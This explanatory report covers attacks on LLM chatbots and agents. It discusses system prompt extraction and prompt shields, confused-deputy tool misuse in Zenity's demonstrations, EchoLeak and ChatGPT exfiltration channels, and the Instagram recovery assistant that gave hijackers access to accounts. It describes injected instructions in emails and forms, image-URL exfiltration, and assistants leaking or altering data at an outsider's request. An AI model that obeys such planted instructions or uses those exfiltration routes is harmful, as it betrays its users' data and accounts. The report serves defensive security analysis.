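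Longer prompts are harder to recover. Li and colleagues found this when they ran an older attack on prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack also did worse when the attacker could see only the final answer and not the intermediate steps. Their own method, ExtraHerO, rebuilds a prompt section by section. Against chatbots running on GPT-4o, it recovered an average of 31 percent of the keywords that define a prompt's structure, such as tool names and rules, compared with 20 percent for the best older method. Against six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, the figure ranged from 4 to 77 percent. An attacker who targets an agent will therefore often get an incomplete and partly wrong description of how it works.

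### Prompt shields

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to keep its instructions confidential. About 52 percent of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' field test had one. The researchers don't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one, so that figure alone doesn't show that the sentence is useless. But even if all 136 did, about 80 percent of the applications with such a sentence would have leaked.

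A prompt shield is protective text that the deployer adds to the system prompt. In *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), a language model wrote five shields, and software tested each one against 50 attack queries and a set of ordinary questions. The model then wrote five more, using the best earlier shields as examples. This process ran for up to ten rounds. The scoring heavily penalised any shield that reduced the quality of ordinary answers by more than a tenth.

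The researchers then tested the finished shields with attacks they had not used for tuning. They also tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt.

| Requests | Model | No defence | Output filter | Tuned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 8% |
| Standard set | GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 5% |
| Standard set | GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 4% |
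| Same set, asking for another language | GPT-5-mini | 35% | 32% | 9% |
| Same set, asking for another language | GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 6% |
| Same set, asking for another language | GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 11% | 3% |

*Average share of attempts that revealed the meaning of the prompt, for 30 application-style prompts, from Jawad and Brunel.*

The filter worked well until the attacker asked for a translation of the prompt, which shares few word sequences with the original. Zhang and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023, when they extracted Bing Chat's prompt in Japanese translation. They also found that a filter protected the weakest model they tested almost completely but did little for the strongest, which was better at following requests to disguise its output.

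The tuned shields worked much better and did not measurably worsen ordinary answers. A sentence forbidding disclosure reduced leaks on the standard set only from 42 to 28 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 59 to 51 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt also helped in Sahu and colleagues' tests, but unevenly. For the structured format described above, leaks fell from 61 to 4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 96 to 63 percent on GPT-4.1-mini. In the example they print, the reworded prompt still contains the secret key, which the developer could simply have removed.

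Attackers who adapt their queries get further. Zheng and colleagues gave four leading models of January 2026 a long description of known attacks and told them how to respond. This reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt by 18 percent, from 0.72 to 0.59. A simple instruction reduced it by only 6 percent, and extraction from Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly more successful with that instruction than without it. A similarity of 0.59 does not mean that 59 percent of the prompt leaked, since two system prompts on similar subjects would also resemble each other. Jawad and Brunel used fixed lists of single queries, so their results provide little evidence about attackers who change tactics during a conversation.

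Anyone who controls the model itself can use stronger defences, some of which replace the written prompt with learned numbers that don't correspond to words. In Yang and colleagues' tests on three small open models, these cut leakage to between 1 and 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 for protective wording. But the usefulness of ordinary answers fell from about 7 points to between 4 and 5.

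The researchers' own defence, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds learned numbers after the confidentiality instruction. They designed it after measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next. In successful attacks, attention shifted from the confidentiality instruction towards the attacker's words, starting with the first token of the reply. AREA shifts it back towards the instruction. It protected prompts about as well as the learned replacements, and its usability was more than 33 percent higher. A company that rents a model would normally need the provider or platform to install such a defence.

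### Can a system prompt be a secret?

The argument against relying on a chatbot's instructions staying secret is that a model can output whatever it can read, an attacker may try many times, and no known defence reduces the chance of success per try to zero.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* tries then fail with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

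1 − (1−*p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Zhang and colleagues considered a similar number of tries realistic. A defence ten times as good, with *p* = 0.1%, reduces the chance to about 10 percent, but 1,000 tries raise it back to about 63 percent.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If one chatbot in a hundred revealed its prompt to anybody and the rest never did, the average success rate per try would again be 1 percent, but 100 tries against a randomly chosen chatbot would still succeed only 1 percent of the time. The table above leaves the same uncertainty. The standard set contains 59 attacks, and on average each revealed 8 percent of the shielded GPT-5-mini prompts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 59 attacks would reveal about 99 percent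 of the prompts. If every attack revealed the same prompts, the total would be only 8 percent. Jawad and Brunel report averages, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, who learns from each reply. According to the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), one group of researchers raised the average success rate from 17.7 to 86.2 percent by using several rounds of conversation. The formula gives every try the same chance of success, so it would underestimate how likely such an attack is to succeed. A deployer can limit the number of tries or use detectors that monitor a series of queries.

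The other premises also need some qualification. An output filter can stop text the model has produced, but the translation results show that a simple one fails easily. As for the third premise, Jawad and Brunel did record success rates of 0 percent for some combinations of prompts and attacks, but they rounded to whole percentages, so a true rate of 0.4 percent would also appear as 0. At that rate, an attacker would have a 33 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

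When an attack rarely succeeds, the attacker also has trouble telling the real prompt from one the chatbot made up. If only one try in a hundred works, there may be no second copy to compare it with. A stolen access key is easier to verify because the thief can try using it.

The 63 percent is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for a particular chatbot. Whatever the exact number, a deployer should assume that the prompt will leak and leave out anything that would cause serious harm if it became public. A public chatbot may face thousands of strangers over several years, and one success is enough to put the prompt online permanently.

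### What a leaked prompt is worth

Shields can still be useful. Some people sell prompts on online marketplaces, and Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone with the prompt can essentially reproduce a product that consists of a prompt and a rented model. A small developer whose business depends on a prompt has good reason to make copying harder, even if a determined rival will eventually succeed. A shop whose chatbot relies on order records and other private systems has less reason to do so, because its prompt describes tools that the copier doesn't have.

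Another argument for secrecy is that a leaked prompt helps with later attacks. Li and colleagues tested this by trying to make GPT-4o chatbots depart from their instructions and print a harmless phrase. They succeeded 13 percent of the time without an extracted prompt and 41 to 77 percent of the time when they included one in the attack, depending on the extraction method.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because the researchers also changed the wording of the attack. The extraction method with the smallest benefit had recovered only 0.3 percent of the structural keywords, yet it still tripled the success rate. The text it recovered can hardly have told the attacker much about the chatbot's rules. The new wording, or the mere presence of a long passage, may explain much of the gain. (The paper's text gives that smallest gain as 6.67 percent, but its table implies 27 percentage points.)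 Knowing a chatbot's tools and limits plausibly helps an attacker, but this experiment doesn't establish how much.

### OWASP's advice and the published prompts

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes prompt leakage among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* nevertheless says that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". Developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The fault lies in storing a password in the prompt, for example, or in relying on the model to enforce rules about which users may see which records.

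OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 written in its prompt. An attacker who reads the limit may look for a way around it, but knowing the number doesn't let anyone exceed it if the bank's payment software enforces the limit. OWASP also points out that an attacker can work out many of a chatbot's rules without seeing their wording, by using the chatbot and watching what it refuses.

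Its main advice is to keep credentials and permission structures in systems that the model cannot read, and to enforce critical controls in ordinary software. It also recommends checking the model's output independently rather than relying on an instruction in the prompt. Many companies still rely on such instructions. Of the 62 companies in Patsakis and colleagues' collection, 35 had at least one defence against injection in the prompts examined, and most of these only told the model not to disclose its instructions. The collection consists mostly of leaks, so it contains few cases where such an instruction worked.

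Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has posted Claude's with its release notes since July 2024. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of these with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up about a third of the published text but only 9 percent of the leaked text, most of which described tools and procedures. In four of the five pairs, 76 to 94 percent of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appeared in the leaked one, which is good evidence that those four leaks are largely genuine. In the fifth pair, only 38 percent did.

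Anthropic has published the part that explains how Claude should behave, while the longer technical part seems to have become public without its help. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Zheng and colleagues could therefore compare an extracted prompt with the official text, which is rarely possible for a commercial model, and they found a similarity of 0.89. They also found that Grok disclosed its instructions without resistance, which they regard as a design choice rather than a weakness. An attacker gains nothing by extracting a prompt that is already public, and the company that published it can't be tempted to rely on its secrecy.

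### The Claude Opus 4.5 document

In late November 2025, Richard Weiss published a long text that he had recovered from Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. The text, which became known as the "soul document", described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. It looked like part of a system prompt, and it easily passed the agreement test because separate runs of the model produced nearly the same wording.

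Claude had memorised much of the text during training, and the text was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed in early December that the text came from a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were fairly faithful.

The case does not fit the definition of prompt extraction well, because no deployer had put the text in the model's input. Deleting the entire system prompt would not have removed the document, and an output filter that compares replies with the prompt would have found nothing to block. The first premise of the argument against secrecy therefore needs to be broader, since a model may also output text from its training data.

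The results for the 41 models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5, are also harder to interpret, because a consistency score can't distinguish instructions in a model's current input from a document it has memorised. Telling them apart requires knowing what the input contained, as Anthropic did here. The leak seems to have done little harm, since Anthropic already intended to release the document and published a full version as Claude's constitution in January 2026.

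## Misuse of connected tools and data

An outsider who misuses a chatbot's tools acts with the chatbot's permissions, whereas one who extracts its system prompt gets only text. Tool misuse makes the chatbot a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 essay about lost billing records.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the computer, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there.

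The billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned its name and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Nothing had checked the customer's own permissions. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the special permission on its directory, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. It should have written the statistics with its own permission and the debugging information with the customer's.

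Hardy rejects having the compiler check for suspicious file names, because it would need a list of every sensitive file, including those added later, and because some people had good reason to write in that directory. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until the compiler received its new permission. A deployer can likewise make a chatbot's previously correct behavior wrong by adding a tool, even if the model and the rest of the prompt stay the same.

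Some retellings change a detail that affects the remedy. In *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, the compiler needs the billing file because it records each customer's computing time there. In Hardy's version, the compiler did not need that file, and its permission was too broad. Restricting the compiler to the statistics file would have protected the billing records in Hardy's version, but that fix would not work in the version in the slides. In both versions, the statistics file would still have been exposed, since a customer could have named it instead.

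Tymshare's first repair let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but other programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for their debugging file instead of a name, and they could not pass one for the billing file unless they already had it.

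### The argument for chatbots

An order number typed into a shop's chat window is like the file name that Hardy's customer supplied. It identifies an order without showing that the person typing may see it. The general argument that chatbots are confused deputies has three premises:

1. A sentence does not carry its speaker's permissions.
2. The chatbot calls its tools with its own credentials, the keys or tokens by which other software recognises it.
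3. The model sometimes does what a sentence asks even though the speaker has no right to it.

If these premises are true, anyone who can talk to the chatbot can sometimes use its permissions, unless software outside the model attaches the speaker's identity to each tool call. The third premise is necessary because if the model never obeyed the wrong person, nobody could misuse its permissions this way.

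The safest claim seems to be that a sentence can't prove who typed it, since anyone can type "I am the account owner." A message containing a one-time code from the owner's phone may be an exception, because the code is good evidence of identity. But this only works if ordinary software checks the code against the one the company sent, since a stranger might get the model to accept a wrong code.

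The surrounding application often records who wrote each message, as Slack does for employees' posts. That information is effectively lost if an assistant combines everyone's messages into one prompt and calls its tools through a single account.

Some chatbots use their own credentials to reach data, and others use the permissions of the person they serve. Many customer-service chatbots use their own, because the company owns the records and an anonymous visitor has no account for the chatbot to use. Personal assistants usually act with the user's permission. When a user connects ChatGPT to Gmail, for example, the assistant reads the mailbox with that user's permission, and a stranger in a separate session should have no access to it. But the text that reaches a personal assistant may come from someone else, such as the sender of an email, who can then try to make the assistant act with the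 user's permissions.

The tests on chatbot plugins showed that models vary widely in how often they obey the wrong person, so a deployer can lower the risk by choosing a resistant model. The remaining failures matter more when a chatbot can use tools than when it can only reply with text, because a single email can leak a customer database and nobody can recall it.

For some tasks, it may be enough for a chatbot to be as hard to deceive as the employee it replaces. Companies already accept that call-centre employees, who also use the company's credentials, sometimes believe a liar. But the comparison has limits. A chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh, so it is less likely than an employee to notice that the same person is trying for the fifth time. A story that works on one chatbot may also work on every other chatbot that runs on the same model. And companies don't rely on their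 employees' judgement alone, since a large refund often needs a supervisor's approval.

### Excessive agency

Hardy's compiler had permission to write to a whole directory when it needed only one file. OWASP calls the equivalent fault in a chatbot "excessive agency", another of its ten main risks, and identifies three causes. An application may have functions it doesn't need, permissions too broad for the functions it does need, or too much freedom to act without a person's approval.

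OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises incoming email. Its developer chose a mail extension that can also send messages, and a malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented the theft by choosing an extension that can only read mail, requesting read-only permission from the mail service, or requiring the user to press "send". An assistant that can delete every message could also do so because of a misunderstanding, and OWASP's definition covers such honest mistakes as well as attacks.

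The security company Zenity gave a good demonstration of excessive agency in August 2025. Microsoft had published an example of how the consulting firm McKinsey handled customer enquiries with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents without programming. Zenity's researchers built a copy of that agent, which answered incoming email without human involvement and could access a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps its clients' details and history.

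Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity sent the agent a series of emails. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), the agent first revealed its data sources and tools, then emailed him account records. Zenity's summary, *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), says the attacker could take the entire CRM.

Sharbat said such agents often filter their inputs and outputs, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Nothing outside the model checked the sender's identity against the records the agent was retrieving. In OWASP's terms, the agent's functions were reasonable, because a support agent has to read customer records and answer email. But its permissions were too broad, since one enquiry rarely requires more than one customer's record, and it could send any message without approval.

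This demonstration used a replica, so no McKinsey client lost data. The researchers also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them could reach sensitive records. Microsoft paid Zenity $8,000 and changed the product so that the researchers' attack emails no longer worked.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, doubts that Microsoft's fix solved the problem, because an attacker can put the same request in different words. Another demonstration gives his view some support. In it, a coding assistant refused to search for secret keys but complied when a researcher described the keys differently. Microsoft's fix made the model less likely to obey the original attack, but as far as the public accounts show, an agent built the same way would still have access to the whole database.

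### Two workplace assistants in Slack

Zenity attacked a copy, but Rodney Beede of the family-safety company Life360 has reported on two assistants that employees were using. *Confused Deputies in Slack* (2026), Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, summarises a month of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. One assistant, "Saturday", helped employees with IT and security, and the other, DevBot, helped software developers. Such assistants connect to email, Zoom meetings, code on GitHub and internal documents.

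The finding closest to Hardy's story is that the assistants used service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person, with more permissions than the employee who was asking. Anyone allowed to talk to the assistants could therefore ask for actions that the company's other software would have refused that person. As with Tymshare's operating system, nothing checked the rights of whoever made the request.

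In conversations with several participants, an assistant also leaked Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. This is a different failure from an over-privileged account, because an assistant may be allowed to read Anna's mailbox for her but not to share its contents with Ben, who is in the same thread. The assistant needs to track whose request it is answering and who will see the answer.

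GitHub access continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. This fault in revoking permissions didn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it made the other faults worse because a worried employee who tried to cut off the assistant would have failed.

The testers also used prompt injection to obtain part of a service account's credentials. An attacker with the complete credentials might no longer need the chatbot. Finally, the testers tricked an assistant into posting a phishing message in a channel read by the whole staff. Phishing messages imitate a trustworthy sender to steal information or money, and employees would probably be less suspicious of one from their own company's assistant than of an email from a stranger.

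These findings came from an authorised test. Beede reports no harm from real attackers, and the abstract lists no repairs. The test is useful because it found these faults in working products, but it covered only two assistants, too few to show how common the faults are elsewhere.

### An assistant with only its user's permissions

The natural remedy for an over-privileged service account is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking. Ben could then ask about Anna's mailbox without getting anything from it. This would stop a good deal of misuse, but it does not protect users from malicious instructions in the documents their own assistants read.

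Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to summarise a document from a supplier. The document contains a hidden instruction to find her company's latest contracts and send them to an outside address. She is allowed to read the contracts, and the assistant is allowed to read them for her, so every permission check succeeds. The assistant then uses her authority to carry out the supplier's instruction, which makes it a "confused deputy".

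Capabilities would help if she wanted only the summary, because she could give the assistant access to that one document and not to the contracts. But many people buy such assistants to search all their files and messages at once.

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An assistant with all three is exposed to data theft, because an outsider can use the untrusted content to give it instructions to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

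An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending it. Its answer may include an image that the user's browser fetches from an outside server, and the image's web address can contain data. The server's owner receives that data when the browser requests the image.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files, had all three parts of the trifecta. In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, published an attack on it called EchoLeak. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the instructions could lead the model to put internal information into an image address. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

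EchoLeak worked without Copilot exceeding the employee's permissions. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images, but the researchers bypassed all of them. Copilot lacked a check on the flow of data, so text from an unknown sender could determine where internal information went. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore also a demonstration, but on a real product rather than a replica.

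Two months later, Zenity showed a similar attack on ChatGPT connected to Google Drive. The attacker only had to know the victim's email address. ChatGPT searched the victim's files for secret keys and sent them out through an invisible image. In another version, the attack changed ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that it later recommended malicious software to a victim who had asked for help with code. Starting a new conversation would not have prevented this. OpenAI blocked the attack and paid a $1,111 bounty.

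### Unexpected ways out

Removing every tool that lets an assistant send data to outsiders may not break the trifecta. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found in 2026 that the underlying infrastructure can still provide a way for data to leave.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, environments that OpenAI keeps separate for each account. The containers had no direct connection to the internet or to one another, but they could all reach the same internal package service because they sometimes needed to install software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that this service let a container attach text to an item and let containers from other accounts read that text, a result Check Point called "a shared clipboard".

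An attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to look there, for example through a shared conversation. ChatGPT would then find a task the attacker had left, carry it out with the victim's permissions and leave the result for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, it passed on email data from a connected Gmail account while giving the victim an ordinary answer.

The victim had little chance of noticing the theft. The Austrian report *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (medianet, 2026) says the only sign was a label that ChatGPT recorded beside the answer after reading the mail. A warning that late can help an investigator but can't prevent the theft.

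The package service had no barrier between accounts, and nothing stopped private email from entering it. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the instance. Neither report describes an actual theft of email by this route. But according to medianet, Check Point traces a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to the same internal service. If that is right, this flaw did cause harm, though in a separate incident.

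Researchers found two other ways to extract data from ChatGPT in 2026. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the supposedly isolated code environment could send data to the public internet. One malicious prompt was enough to start sending out the user's messages and uploaded files. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a flaw, since repaired, in ChatGPT's web page previews that let data leak despite Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to restrict how data can leave.

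Restrictions on outgoing data are still useful. A missing barrier in a package service is an ordinary software fault, and shutting the service down closes that path however an attacker words the prompt. By contrast, Bargury expected rewording to defeat Microsoft's repair of the support agent. But the restrictions have to cover every way out through anything the assistant's software can reach, and these are much harder to list than the assistant's tools.

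### Attacks that change information

The trifecta describes data theft, but some attacks on connected assistants steal no data. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, an attacker sent a Google Gemini user a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Gemini gave the attacker's details instead. No private data left the mailbox and Gemini stayed within its permissions, but a user who trusted the answer would have paid the attacker. Google had closed Zenity's report by August 2025, and *Pwn the Enterprise* mentions no fix.

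Zenity's attack on Einstein, an assistant in Salesforce's customer database, altered customer records. The attacker submitted an enquiry through a company's public web form. When a sales representative later asked Einstein about open enquiries, it changed every contact's email address to one the attacker controlled. Messages meant for customers would then have gone to the attacker first. The attack worked only where the company had switched on an additional action for Einstein. Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers were working on a fix but gave no date.

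Both attacks were demonstrations with no known victims. Security engineers would call them failures of integrity, because information became wrong, whereas EchoLeak was a failure of confidentiality, because information reached someone who should not have it. Blocking outgoing messages would not have prevented the false bank details. The assistant would have needed a rule about which sources it could take bank details from, for example one that allowed the company's own supplier records but not an unsolicited email.

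Permissions therefore control what an assistant may read or change for a particular user, but not which text may influence an action or where the results may go. A deployer could strictly control both by cutting off private data and tools as soon as any outside text enters the conversation. That would be safe, but it would make an email assistant useless, because its main job is to read what other people have sent. Less drastic designs try to limit what outside text can affect.

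### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. This was the largest loss connected with a company's own AI tool, though it may have had nothing to do with prompt injection. According to Binance's November 3 account, summarised in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), a software engineer downloaded malicious code as an assignment for a fake job interview. On October 20, the attacker used that engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool and compromise two colleagues' computers. Nine days later, the attacker started the theft from one of those computers, using credentials stolen from the other colleague.

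Binance has not said publicly whether text steered the AI tool or the attacker simply used its permissions.

The missing checks are easier to identify on the engineers' computers than in the tool. One computer held a token for deploying software, and the attacker used the stolen credentials to do so. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps required a model. He listed an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional weaknesses.

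Binance has since rebuilt the tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system. On November 28, co-chief executive Yi He said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. She said it would now limit employees to the information their jobs require and bring in three outside companies for security audits, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Her remarks concerned employees' access and do not establish that the AI tool itself had too many permissions. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of assets and said it was repaying every customer whose funds the hackers had stolen, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

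## Account takeover through a chatbot

The Binance attacker needed stolen credentials to act as an engineer, but an attacker can take over an account through a support chatbot without stealing any, because these chatbots are often set up to reset passwords and change contact details.

In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of someone else's account. Chatbots have made this possible in at least three ways. The chatbot may change the account's recovery settings so that the outsider receives the reset link. Its reply may contain code that runs in a signed-in user's browser. Or the system behind the chatbot may accept a claimed identity without proof and treat the outsider's requests as the owner's. Two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone, stopped outsiders in the first case but did much less in the other two.

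### Instagram's recovery assistant

Account recovery is difficult for any company because an owner who has lost both their password and access to their old email account lacks the usual proof of identity, just as an impostor does.

Instagram's users had complained about its customer support for years. In the *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), a federal class action, the plaintiffs accuse Meta, Instagram's owner, of doing nothing for people who lose their accounts to hackers. They blame layoffs in customer support in late 2022 and early 2023, and cite a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270 to 740 percent in a year. These are one side's allegations, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, also quotes a blogger who says recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

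In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that its AI assistant would typically reply in under five seconds and could resolve account problems "from start to finish". It could reset passwords, among other actions, on Facebook and, "in the future, on Instagram". Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions when it used AI for content enforcement, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but made no such promise about account recovery.

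Hackers found the weakness within weeks. Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach occurred on April 17 and that the company discovered it on May 31, about six weeks later.

By then the method was spreading on Telegram, a messaging service. Hackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also said they had taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The beauty retailer Sephora lost its account around the same time, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human.

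Meta explained the fault on June 5 in letters to state attorneys general. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska, the recovery tool, High Touch Support, let locked-out users request a password reset link by email. The system should have rejected the request if the address they supplied differed from the one registered to the account. Because of a bug, it did not check this properly and sent reset links to addresses unconnected to the account.

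Whoever received the link could choose a new password, which was enough to log in unless the owner had turned on 2FA. The hackers said their method failed against accounts with 2FA, and KrebsOnSecurity notes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped it.

### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta told the state of Maine that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine. Nebraska had 37, a figure Meta calls an upper bound in its letter to that state. SecurityWeek reasons that the total is an upper bound too.

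Meta counted users who met three conditions: someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no 2FA, and an unauthorized person had probably entered the account. The last condition is a judgement, and Meta says the legitimate owners may have accessed some of these accounts. This is plausible, since a locked-out owner who asks for a link to be sent to a new address would leave much the same record as a thief.

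The count excludes cases in which a hacker reset someone's password but 2FA then kept the hacker out. Those people kept their accounts, but their old passwords no longer worked.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the harm. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. They could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and seen which other accounts were linked. Direct messages also include what other people wrote, and the count leaves out those whose own accounts were not taken over.

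### Where press reports and Meta's letter differ

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the figure as "at least" 20,225, which turns Meta's upper bound into a lower one. The duration is disputed as well. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the flaw had existed for several months, based on Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed. Meta has the records and is better placed to date the first theft, though it also has an interest in a short period. The flaw may have been there before the first theft that Meta could identify.

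The more important disagreement is about whether the flaw let attackers bypass 2FA. Quartz (2026) reported that it did, but both Meta and the hackers said it did not. The confusion may come from a code that appears in the hackers' video. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) describes how the assistant sent a verification code to the hacker's own email address and accepted it when the hacker passed it back. The code looks like a second factor, but it only proved that the hacker could read email at that address and was no evidence of who owned the Instagram account.

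Press reports and Meta also differ on what the assistant did. The press reports say it added a new email address to the victim's account and then offered a password reset. Meta says the system sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. Both may describe the same procedure, with the press reporting what appeared on screen and Meta what happened in the code. But if the press reports are literally right, the chatbot could change the account's contact details, which is a greater power than sending a link.

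Attackers may also have used AI-generated video of their victims to pass an automated identity check when one appeared, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* repeats the claim from a blog, The CyberSec Guru, and Meta does not mention it in its letter.

### Repairs and later developments

Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the abuse, removed the faulty code from its live systems and cancelled every outstanding link the code had generated. It required users of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity at a security checkpoint before doing anything else, and told them to reset their passwords. But some users reported that the hacks continued after Instagram began sending password notices, according to this week in security.

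In the letter, Meta promised to fix the comparison of email addresses before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. It is unclear whether Meta has relaunched it. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* (2026) is aimed at people who might join a class action, but no lawsuit over the incident seems to be public. The *Isgur* case is older than the tool and concerns Meta's support for hacked users in general.

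### Prompt injection, confused deputy or ordinary bug?

Security experts could not agree on what kind of attack this was. The question has practical consequences because each name suggests a different repair.

Arthur's *When the Help Desk Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called the attack a form of prompt injection. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* reports that experts told Reuters much the same. On this view, Meta should make the model harder to manipulate by training it, testing it with hostile messages and filtering what users type. These precautions are sensible for any chatbot, but they would have been of little use here, because an honest owner who has lost access to an old mailbox would make practically the same request as the hackers. A filter strict enough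 to stop the hackers would also have turned away the people the tool was for.

Willison (2026) thought the incident "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection and advised, "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!" This suggests removing the chatbot's ability to complete a recovery alone. It could still explain the procedure or collect information, but something else would decide whether to allow the recovery. That change would have protected the accounts even if the model accepted every false claim, but users would have lost much of the speed that Meta was advertising.

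Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) and The Decoder both describe the assistant as a confused deputy, with permission to change accounts but apparently no way to verify that it was dealing with their owners. On this view, the chatbot can keep that permission if software outside the model checks the requester's right to each change. Arthur, which sells monitoring for AI systems, similarly recommends independent verification that cannot be completed within the same chat. A code sent to an address that the requester has just typed in would not meet that requirement.

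Meta called it a bug in "a separate code path" and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". If that account is complete, Meta can repair the comparison without changing the chatbot, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as dangerous.

Meta's instructions to the assistant are not public, so it is unclear whether the attack was prompt injection. It was if Meta told the assistant to verify ownership first and the hackers persuaded it not to. But Meta may have told it to pass on any address the user gave and leave verification to the recovery system, in which case the assistant worked as instructed. Meta's wording fits the second possibility better, though the company has an obvious interest in clearing its AI product of blame.

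Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, avoided this difficulty by comparing the attack with the tricks criminals play on human support staff. Social engineering is a fair description whatever the instructions were, because the hackers pretended to be the account owners. But it doesn't help much in choosing a fix, since a company can respond to a deceived employee with more training or stricter procedures.

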